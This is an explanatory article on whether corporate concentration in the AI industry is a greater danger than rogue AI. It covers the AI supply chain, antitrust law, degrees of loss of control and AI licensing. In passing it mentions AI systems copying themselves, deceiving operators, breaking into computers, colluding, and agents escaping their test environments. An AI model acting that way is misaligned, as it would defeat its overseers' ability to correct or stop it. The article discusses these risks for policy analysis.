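# Corporate concentration or rogue AI: the antitrust argument about AI's main danger

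## Background: the AI supply chain, competition law and catastrophic risk

The antitrust argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that the technology's main danger is the power of the few companies that control its chips, cloud computing, data and models. It developed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute, two US advocacy groups, published reports on concentrated power in AI in 2023, and legal scholars and some officials took up the subject. Supporters generally want governments to deal with corporate power before they write rules against rogue AI, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Many add that such rules would shield the largest companies from competition. Critics answer that loss of control is a separate danger, which more competition would not remove and might make worse.

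The argument's supporters want more than antitrust law. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) use "antimonopoly" for a wider program that also includes utility-style regulation, industrial policy, publicly owned alternatives and cooperatives. The antimonopoly camp is therefore everyone who treats concentrated private power as the main problem to solve in AI, whichever of these tools they prefer.

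### The AI stack

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers that the industry calls the stack. Gambacorta and Shreeti count five layers in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*: chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman count four, because they include data in the model layer. Firms must buy or own very different things to compete in each layer.

The AI supply chain starts with chips. Training a model requires an enormous number of simultaneous calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, are well suited to this. Designing a new chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The chip also needs software. Nvidia, the market leader, sells its GPUs with a programming environment called CUDA, which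 has become the industry standard, so customers who switch chips must also switch tools. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all AI chips. TSMC in turn relies on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Narechania and Sitaraman put the price of one machine at up to $200 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now design their own AI chips, but they also pay outside factories to make them.

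The cloud layer consists of data centers full of these chips, along with the power, cooling and networks that keep them running. Few companies can afford to build it. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Model developers without that kind of money rent computing capacity, usually from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Leaving a cloud provider is expensive because providers charge customers to move their data elsewhere and tie them to proprietary software.

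Developers trained early models mostly on public text and images, which cost little to collect. As they use up the good public material, private data becomes more valuable, and the owners of large online services already have it. Gambacorta and Shreeti point to Google, Meta and Microsoft training models on data from Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn. A newcomer must license such data or do without it. There is also a feedback loop in which users' activity helps improve a product and the improved product attracts more users, though the benefit of extra data may shrink as the dataset grows.

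At the model layer, a developer uses chips, cloud services and data to build a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many different products can build on. The main expense is compute, the computing power used to train and run the model, which developers often count in operations, or FLOP. Narechania and Sitaraman give the early 2023 example of LLaMA-65B, a modest model even then, which Meta trained on $25 million worth of Nvidia chips, spending another $100,000 on power. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (API). Others publish the model's parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users of an open-weights model don't depend on its developer, but they still depend on whoever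 owns the chips and the cloud.

Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Start-ups can enter this layer by paying for API access or downloading an open model, which is why there are so many of them. But they lack distribution, whereas a company that already runs an operating system, an office suite or a search engine can put its own assistant in front of every user by default.

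Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) traced ChatGPT through the whole supply chain. The application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. A firm can also operate in several layers of the chain. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, read the annual filings of the largest publicly listed US companies in AI and found that each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three or four by 2020–24. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, build frontier models but sell little in the way of chips or cloud services, and they get computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals. Some of their suppliers therefore also compete with them.

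### Market power and market concentration

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing its business. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The two differ, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Concentration can be calculated from sales figures, while market power depends on how customers and rivals could respond to a firm's conduct. A market with only two firms is highly concentrated, but if they compete for every customer, they may have little market power. The OECD says that the markets for chips and cloud computing are both concentrated, and that whether this harms competition depends partly on how the firms in them behave.

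The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionately more weight. In a hypothetical market where five firms hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the squares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, so the HHI is 2,250. Ten firms with 10 percent each would give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000.

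US merger authorities use the HHI to decide which mergers to presume illegal. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. The companies then have to rebut the presumption.

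When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*² in the HHI, which rises by 2*ab*. If the two smallest firms in the invented market merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, to 2,550. The merger would fall under the presumption even though the new firm, with 25 percent, would be no bigger than the current second-largest firm. In the market of ten equal firms, a merger of any two would raise the HHI by 200, to 1,200, well below the threshold.

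The 1,800 figure dates from 1982. The authorities raised it in 2010 and went back to it in 2023. When the Trump administration took over, the new heads of both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines for the sake of stability, as Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* recounts.

Every HHI also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Nvidia's share is smaller if the market is all computer chips than if it is only AI chips, and the OECD estimates that the company's 2025 share of AI chips was much smaller in China than worldwide. Much antitrust litigation is about how to define the market.

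### The three tools of US antitrust law

US competition law is based mainly on two statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, says both statutes aim to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court interprets this as banning only unreasonable restraints, but courts accept no excuse for the most obvious ones, such as price-fixing between rivals. A company that breaks the Act faces fines of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only for deliberate and clear violations. Private parties can sue for three times their losses. Section 1 comes up in debates about AI safety because frontier developers are competitors, and a promise between them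 to slow down is an agreement.

Section 2 of the same Act bans monopolization, along with attempts and conspiracies to monopolize, but it does not ban monopoly itself. A George Mason University guide explains in lay terms that a monopoly becomes illegal when the company is "cheating or not competing fairly". A chip designer can legally win nearly every customer with better chips, but it might break the law if it kept them by punishing buyers who tried a rival's product.

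Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) bans mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Since 1976 companies planning large deals have had to notify the government before completing them, and the authorities can go to court to stop a deal before it harms anyone.

The European Union has close counterparts in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (agreements), Article 102 (abuse of a dominant position) and the EU Merger Regulation.

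None of the three American tools applies to a company that grows very large lawfully and without buying other companies. That is one reason the antimonopoly camp looks beyond antitrust. Narechania and Sitaraman add that antitrust enforcement happens after the fact, case by case, and often takes years, and that courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. They prefer rules that shape the market beforehand.

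### Rogue AI and the rules against it

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts against human intentions and that people can no longer correct or stop. Researchers and officials more often speak of "loss of control", but they define the term differently. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compares definitions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes cases where recovery is possible. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a much broader definition that includes systems that operate beyond their intended scope or change their safety constraints without authorization.

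Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and costly but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The scale is useful when two people seem to disagree about whether rogue AI is real. Senator Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that developers were already losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He could be right, and a skeptic could also be right that nothing close to strict loss of control has happened.

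Catastrophic-risk policy means rules to prevent mass harm from advanced AI, whether a system causes the harm by itself or a person uses one to cause it. The rules come in four main kinds.

- **Disclosure.** Developers must tell the government or the public something. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, includes loss of control among the safety incidents that frontier developers have to report. A proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, covered in October 2026, would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.
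- **Required testing.** Somebody must examine the model for dangerous abilities or behavior. The EU code has developers assess the risk of loss of control and reduce it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy the job of evaluating how likely it is.
- **Licensing.** No one may train or release certain models without prior government approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency with this power in May 2023, and Microsoft soon published a similar plan. A power to block releases comes close to licensing even where developers need not apply for permission first. Senate negotiators were seeking one in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
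- **Limits on pace.** These include pauses and caps on the compute that a developer may use in training. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause in 2023. A government can impose such a limit, or the companies can agree on one among themselves, in which case they have to reckon with section 1.

Most of these rules apply only to developers above a threshold of compute, revenue or capability. Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is hard to measure, so Microsoft's 2023 plan proposed compute as a stand-in until better tests existed. Experts who spoke to Axios that July objected that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The choice of threshold also matters for competition because it determines whether a rule covers a handful of companies or hundreds.

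Antimonopoly writers worry about entrenchment, the protection of leading firms from new rivals, and about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. The four kinds of rule raise these worries to different degrees. A duty to report incidents costs little and keeps nobody out of the market. Testing can be expensive, and small developers have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Licensing gives an official the power to refuse a license, and established companies have the most to gain from influencing that official. A limit on pace could either preserve the leaders' advantage or give other companies time to catch up.

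### Two separate claims

The antitrust argument is that concentrated corporate power is a greater danger than rogue AI, and that catastrophic-risk policy makes concentration worse. These claims often appear together, but neither implies the other.

Senator Hawley's position shows that someone can accept one claim without the other. In 2023 he told Axios that his big concern was a "huge transfer of power to the biggest corporations", which is close to the first claim. Yet he was also calling for AI licenses at the time, provided that companies other than the giants could meet the terms. He evidently did not think that licensing had to entrench anyone. Someone could just as coherently hold the reverse position, fearing rogue AI above everything else, expecting a licensing system to leave three or four firms in control of the market, and accepting that for the sake of safety.

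The two claims need different evidence. The first compares two harms, one of which would in its worst form happen only once, so past cases are little help in estimating its likelihood. The second is a prediction about markets, which researchers can check against industries that already have licensing or costly safety rules. Evidence that those rules drove small firms out of business would strengthen the second claim without affecting the first.

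## The case that corporate concentration is the main danger

The claim that corporate power is AI's greatest danger comes from a fairly small circle. Kak and Myers West (2023) gave an early full statement of it in *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Several of the institute's members had joined the FTC in 2021 to advise its chair, Lina Khan. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, contributed to the report. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) followed, and then the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), with contributions from the American Economic Liberties Project, Public Citizen and other campaign groups. Because the people overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be, but readers can check each part of their argument separately.

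People who make this case use "concentration" to mean more than market share. In 2023 the AI Now Institute described the core problem as the concentration of economic and political power in the tech industry, particularly in Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration calculated from market shares, would miss much of that power. A company may have few users for its own chatbot and still own the cloud infrastructure that its rivals rent, employ many of the field's researchers and have easy access to the White House.

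According to this argument, a few companies control AI models because they control the scarce inputs to AI. Control of the models gives them power over prices, wages, news, public services and lawmaking, which they then use to stop anyone from correcting the other harms that AI does.

### From inputs to models

The AI Now Institute says the big companies have advantages in data, computing power and geopolitics. Their online services supply the data, and their data centers supply the computing power, which was so scarce in 2023 that Microsoft rationed server hardware among its own AI teams. Governments have also come to see the companies as national assets in a race with China and are reluctant to restrain them. The institute calls AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rent their servers from the big companies and compete to be bought by them.

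The institute cites Microsoft as an example of a company using this control. In March 2023 Microsoft threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing potential competitors to GPT-4. Few companies have an index of the whole web, so a customer who lost access to Bing's had few alternatives. The episode is good evidence that the owner of an input can use it against a rival further along the supply chain, but weaker evidence that the owners of inputs decide who builds models at all, since it concerned one input and one kind of product.

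Khan makes a broader version of this argument. In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, Krugman (2026) interviewed her in July, eighteen months after she left the FTC. She said the agency had heard complaints that Nvidia was a gatekeeper and that cloud companies had privileged access. She worries that a company with a monopoly in one layer of the AI stack will extend it into layers that could otherwise be competitive. She also sees a conflict of interest for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They sell computing power, so they earn more when models use a lot of it, and they may not want models to become efficient.

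The hardest case for this part of the argument is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model performed about as well as the leading American models in early 2025 while using far less computing power. Khan takes it as a warning about letting American giants choose the direction of research, but it also showed that an outsider could catch up without the giants' resources. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of its second report, responds that cheaper models increase demand for AI, that the largest companies are best placed to serve that demand, and that progress at the frontier still depends on scale. Market data is needed to determine whether this remains true.

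### From models to power over everyone else

News is the best example of what control of models can do to people outside the industry. Khan told Krugman that Google used to be a "turnstile to the rest of the web", where readers searched and then clicked through to a publisher's site. Now Google's AI often summarizes the article on the results page, and the reader stays there. Khan called the publishers' figures on lost search traffic "staggering". Publishers still pay for the reporting but lose the audience to Google, and Khan doubts that newsrooms will keep investing on those terms. Google can do this because it owns both the model and the search engine. Khan said it has also used Chrome and its search engine to give its AI services an advantage over other companies'.

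Google dominated search long before it released a chatbot. This fits the Open Markets Institute's 2023 argument that AI would magnify harms that monopolies were already causing: the decline of journalism, low pay for creative work, surveillance advertising, and the abuse of small businesses that depend on large platforms.

The evidence on prices and wages fits the argument less well. The AI Now Institute points out that grocery stores, online marketplaces and insurance brokers use AI and detailed personal data to set prices for customers and pay for workers. Khan mentioned lawsuits over algorithms that allegedly help companies in housing and agriculture fix prices, which is easier where a few companies already dominate. These are real concerns about concentration in housing and agriculture, not in the AI industry. Breaking up the AI industry would not stop landlords from raising rents in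 step with each other, because they don't need a frontier model to do it.

The AI Now Institute's main example from public services is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk. Its officials said that AI could find budget cuts, detect fraud and help decide which federal jobs were "mission critical". According to the institute, reporters repeatedly showed that neither DOGE's teams nor the technology were capable of the work. The institute also feared that Musk could use government data to train models at his own company, xAI. Yet Musk's power over federal agencies came from the president, and xAI was far from dominating the market for models. The case shows what a rich technology executive can do with political backing, which is close to the institute's real subject, but it doesn't show that Musk's power came from controlling AI models.

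Influence over lawmaking is harder to document, because companies rarely announce it. Khan told Krugman that there was a "very serious risk of capture" in the White House's dealings with technology companies, whose chief executives had sat on the stage at the inauguration. She warned that the largest companies could use their access to obtain rules that favored them over start-ups. In November 2026 Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about an essay by OpenAI's head of global affairs, dismissing it as a private company's attempt to promote policies "for its own benefit", according to the institute's *Press* page. Both women describe a motive and an opportunity, but that does not prove that a particular law would have been different in a less concentrated industry.

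### From power to uncorrected harms

The last part of the argument explains why corporate power is the *main* danger and not just one of many. If the companies can defeat any attempt to make them behave better, they can block efforts to address bias, fraud, surveillance and unsafe products. Eleven groups, including Open Markets and the American Economic Liberties Project, made this argument to the Biden administration in December 2023. Their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published, accused the big companies of being ready to "fight even modest efforts to minimize harms".

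Fast Company's May 2023 interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* describes how two employees who had criticized Google left the company. Whittaker, who had organized employees against a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while the company says she chose to go. In 2020 Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru, who had refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. Employees are often the first to notice that a product is dangerous, but Whittaker argues that their warnings do little good if the company can punish them for speaking.

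Small companies can fire critics too, so the argument needs to identify something that only large or dominant companies can do. The AI Now Institute suggests two possibilities. The first is that the companies have become too big to fail. The institute noted that seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in mid-2025. A government that wanted to stop one of them from releasing a product would have to consider the effect on the stock market and on everyone whose pension depends on it. The second is that the companies can use the race with China to present almost any restraint as help for a rival power. Both seem plausible, but companies could use either one to resist a rule on rogue AI as easily as a rule on wages.

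But companies have lost some of these fights. The AI Now Institute's own reports mention cities that banned facial recognition, local campaigns that temporarily halted data center construction in the Netherlands and Chile, and a 2024 ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. Corporate power evidently makes correction slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The institute more or less concedes this when it calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Its staff are campaigners, so they need the companies to be both threatening and beatable.

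This argument has an advantage over most arguments about AI because it doesn't depend on how good the technology becomes. If AI disappoints, the companies will still have used it to collect data, subsidies and political favors. If AI becomes far more capable than people, its owners will be even more powerful, as AI Now also says. Rogue AI, by contrast, requires very capable systems, at least in its severe forms.

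### What "in place of" can mean

These arguments don't establish what to do about rogue AI. Someone who wants governments to tackle corporate power instead of rogue AI could believe that rogue AI is too implausible to need a policy, that it is real but less urgent than corporate power, or that unaccountable companies are the reason AI is unsafe, so curbing them addresses the cause of rogue AI. Each of these beliefs needs its own evidence, but people in the antimonopoly camp move between them, sometimes within one interview.

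### The belief that rogue AI is implausible

Whittaker holds this view most openly. Fast Company interviewed her just after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that AI could soon surpass humans and learn to destroy humanity. She said that she saw no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models, and that people could still unplug the servers. She described such fears as "war-game hypotheticals about a thing that is largely kind of made up", and thought they distracted people from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.

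The AI Now Institute reached a similar position in 2025 by criticizing the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. It called AGI a mythology that companies use to attract investment. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84 percent thought that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it. The institute argued that people who warn of extinction advertise the products they fear by making flawed systems look all-powerful. It said they also encourage an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower.

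The AI Now Institute's language in 2026 is narrower. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was one of ten experts WIRED consulted in November about the dangers of AI. According to the institute's summary, she separated real AI safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended using methods from the established field of risk assessment. Her position allows that AI systems could do serious damage, but not that they could end humanity.

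Whittaker's remark about consciousness is irrelevant to loss of control, which depends on what a system does and whether people can stop it. A system with no inner life could still copy itself, deceive its operators or break into other computers. Her remark about unplugging the servers is a better objection, because strict loss of control requires that nobody can switch the system off, or that nobody will. But it is hard to reconcile with her distrust of the corporations whose employees would have to do the unplugging. If those corporations put profit before safety in everything else, they might be slow to shut down a system that earns them billions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments.

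The survey doesn't help much either. Its questions were about routes to AGI, but a system can be hard to control without being generally intelligent. The survey also predates mid-2025, and AI has improved so much since then that a forecast about the limits of earlier methods is poor evidence about today's systems.

AI Now makes a stronger point when it says that companies profit from talk of all-powerful AI. That is a good reason to discount what the companies say about their own products, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, just as burglary is real even though alarm companies profit from talking about it. Similarly, concern about rogue AI is a distraction only if rogue AI is unlikely or unimportant, so anyone who calls it a distraction has to show that first. Evidence that corporations do harm now, however much of it there is, has no bearing on how likely or important rogue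 AI is.

Khlaaf's appeal to risk assessment is the camp's best reply here. It puts the burden of proof on people who predict extinction, who would have to produce the sort of analysis that engineers expect in other dangerous industries. That is reasonable, but in 2023 the AI Now Institute proposed putting the burden on companies, which would have to demonstrate that they were not doing harm rather than leave the public to find it afterwards. The institute compared AI to finance, where particular disasters are hard to predict but everyone knows they can be severe. By that standard, a developer ought to show that it can control its systems even if nobody can yet prove that they are dangerous. A skeptic about extinction who accepts this principle has a good reason to support tests for loss of control.

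### The belief that corporate power is more urgent

Other members of the camp rank the dangers without dismissing either. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) complained in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the debate over regulation had paid comparatively little attention to market structure, although monopoly and oligopoly could harm users and threaten national security. Someone who fears rogue AI could accept that complaint entirely. The Open Markets Institute went further. Because regulators have limited resources, it asked them to adopt a "clear hierarchy of goals", with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions at the top. It wanted monopoly power at the forefront of the debate, which doesn't require denying that rogue AI is a danger.

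Open Markets has kept to that order. Its current program page, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, still emphasizes the dangers of "concentrated corporate control", but its people now also discuss practical responses to catastrophic risk. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), co-written by institute analyst Daniel Hanley, called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but also proposed a way to structure talks on AI safety. Hanley and Rao probably wouldn't have designed such talks if they thought rogue AI was a fantasy. Similarly, Senator Hawley has called the power of the biggest corporations his big concern, but he has also sponsored a bill on loss of control.

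The trouble is that a ranking needs a comparison, and nearly all the camp's evidence is about one side of it. Suppose that corporate concentration will certainly do an amount of harm *C* over some period, and that strict loss of control would do an amount *R*, with probability *p* over the same period. Going by expected harm, concentration is the greater danger only if

*C* > *p* × *R*, or equivalently *p* < *C*/*R*.

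If strict loss of control would be a thousand times as bad as concentration, concentration ranks first only for someone who puts the probability of loss of control below 0.1 percent. The figure of a thousand is invented, but it is not obviously too high, since strict loss of control includes human extinction. AI Now and Open Markets have gathered much evidence about *C*, but even with twice as much they might still not know whether the inequality holds, because that also depends on *p* and *R*. Some writers think that concentrated power could itself become permanent, which would make *C* far larger, but that is a different argument from one about publishers and rents.

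The camp's better defense is that reducing corporate power should come first because that power stands in the way of everything else, including any serious rule on rogue AI. A legislature that the companies have captured will pass weak safety laws, or none, so it makes sense to weaken the companies before asking it to regulate them. This would justify ranking corporate concentration first even for someone who thought loss of control was the worse outcome.

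A plan that begins with antitrust and turns to safety afterwards has two problems. First, it may reach safety too late if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule against the company until August 2024, with remedies still to be argued. Second, a government need not postpone one job to begin the other, because the two mostly require different people. Antitrust lawyers at the FTC could not test a model for dangerous behavior, and engineers who test models could not litigate a merger. The two kinds of policy do conflict under Open Markets' advice to rely on existing law wherever possible and to build new institutions only where "strictly necessary". That advice favors the camp's own priority, because antitrust law already exists, while an office that tests frontier models for loss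 of control usually has to be created.

### The belief that unaccountable companies make AI unsafe

The remaining view is the most ambitious because, if it is right, there is no need to choose between the two dangers. It holds that AI systems are unsafe because the companies that build them answer to nobody, so a government that curbs the companies will get safer systems. The AI Now Institute comes close to this view when it complains that in 2024 companies rushed out products that were "patently inaccurate, insecure" and dangerous to consumers. It says the question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Whittaker's account of Google also supports this view, since a company that fires people for warning about bias could also fire them for warning about loss of control.

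Khan's example is Boeing, which the US government allowed to buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival, in the late 1990s. Years later, she told Krugman, Boeing's planes were falling apart and people died. She thought the lack of competition "probably played a role", because Boeing no longer had to invest as much. She offered the example mainly as a warning against protecting national champions, and she has not claimed that it settles anything about rogue AI. But it is the closest the camp's case comes to evidence that concentration makes a complicated technology less safe.

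The Boeing case is ambiguous evidence. Khan herself mentioned another cause, a change in Boeing's culture from engineering towards consulting. Boeing also still had a strong competitor in Airbus, and it hurried out the 737 MAX in response to a more efficient Airbus model. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The story could illustrate the danger of having too few rivals or the effect of pressure from the rival Boeing had left.

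AI Now's complaint about rushed products has the same ambiguity. Companies usually rush because they fear someone else will get there first. If that was the reason in 2024, more competitors might not have slowed anyone down. Khan also argues that dominant companies tend to make small improvements to existing technology, while breakthroughs come from outsiders in competitive markets. She means this as an argument for competition, but it could be an argument against it for anyone who fears that AI is advancing faster than people can learn to control it.

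To support the claim, the camp would need evidence that companies in less concentrated markets build safer systems. Examples of large developers cutting corners aren't enough, because they don't show whether small developers do the same. Researchers could compare how often large and small developers find and fix dangerous behavior before release, or track safety spending in an industry before and after a wave of mergers. They would also have to separate the effects of size from those of accountability, since a start-up with 40 employees and no outside inspection is less accountable than a large bank with regulators permanently in its offices.

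The camp has an answer that depends on concentration itself. The AI Now Institute warned in 2023 that so much of industry and government relied on a few technology companies that each had become a "single point of failure". If thousands of hospitals, banks and agencies use one company's model, a flaw in that model reaches all of them. If they were divided evenly among ten models, a flaw in one would do perhaps a tenth of the damage, provided that the others didn't share it. This is a sound argument about how far a failure spreads, but it has less bearing on how likely the failure is. It also gives little reason to think that using more models would contain a system that spreads by its own efforts.

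The camp can also reply that it has always wanted accountability, and that breaking up companies is only one way to get it. AI Now's 2023 proposals support this. It asked for companies to be required to demonstrate that they comply with the law before harm occurs, "similar in orientation" to the way governments regulate food and medicine. Such a rule could make AI safer however many developers there are. But a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and a similar system for AI models would be very close to licensing, which much of the antimonopoly camp opposes.

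## The claim that licensing would protect the largest firms

Some of the companies that would need AI licenses have asked for them, which is one reason people distrust the idea. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, quotes the request in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Microsoft went further and proposed licensing data centers as well as the large models in them.

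Some proposals would license a model's development, others its release, and others the company behind it (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). OpenAI researchers argued that licensing release alone might not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model first.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slightly different system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but developers wouldn't have to wait for its approval.

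Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service), would create a full licensing system. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only Schiff's would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

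### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler provided the theory behind the objection in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Established companies often prefer controls on who may enter the market over subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. Stigler's best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Passengers put up with this because each lost too little to have much reason to study airline policy, while a few airlines had a great deal at stake.

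Stigler's theory doesn't explain why so many sincere people support such rules. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then working at the FTC, suggested an answer using the example of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who never had to meet the Baptists, profited because they had no legal competition for a day.

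Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's story to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists were people who truly feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI suppliers and kept out start-ups and open-source developers.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, makes a case that depends less on anyone's motives. It argues that if only a handful of companies may build the best models, thousands of applications will run on the same few. Those built on the same model would share its security flaws, creating the single point of failure that the AI Now Institute also warned about. Employers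 that all used the same screening tool could all reject the same job applicant. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected the licensed companies to gain influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what users believe, and to dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Some of this was already happening without licenses, since thousands of applications ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when they wrote, so the question is how much worse licensing would make it.

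### The cost of compliance

Small companies suffer most from costs that don't vary with size. If testing, audits and compliance staff cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent, which could easily be more than its profit. Eric Miller, a technology consultant, makes the same point about ten-person start-ups in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), arguing that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing.

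The example assumes that both companies pay the same amount, which may be wrong. If the large company tested ten models a year at $20 million each and the small one tested only one, the large company's share would rise to 2 percent, still only a tenth of the small company's.

One reply is to exempt small developers. The table below shows how exempting developers with revenue under $500 million would affect the hypothetical $20 million cost.

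| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption removes the worst of the problem, since the companies that would have paid a fifth of their revenue now pay nothing. But it also makes compliance costs jump at the threshold, so a company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue spends the entire $20 million gain on compliance. It might prefer to stop growing for a while, or to sell itself to a much larger company that already has a compliance department. A company just above the threshold also still pays about 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion company.

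Anthropic (2026) proposed an exemption of this kind in the policy framework that accompanied Amodei's essay. The rules would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell yet. For such a laboratory, $20 million would be less than 2 percent of its research budget, so the expense would be unlikely to price it out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also set its higher tiers by spending on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

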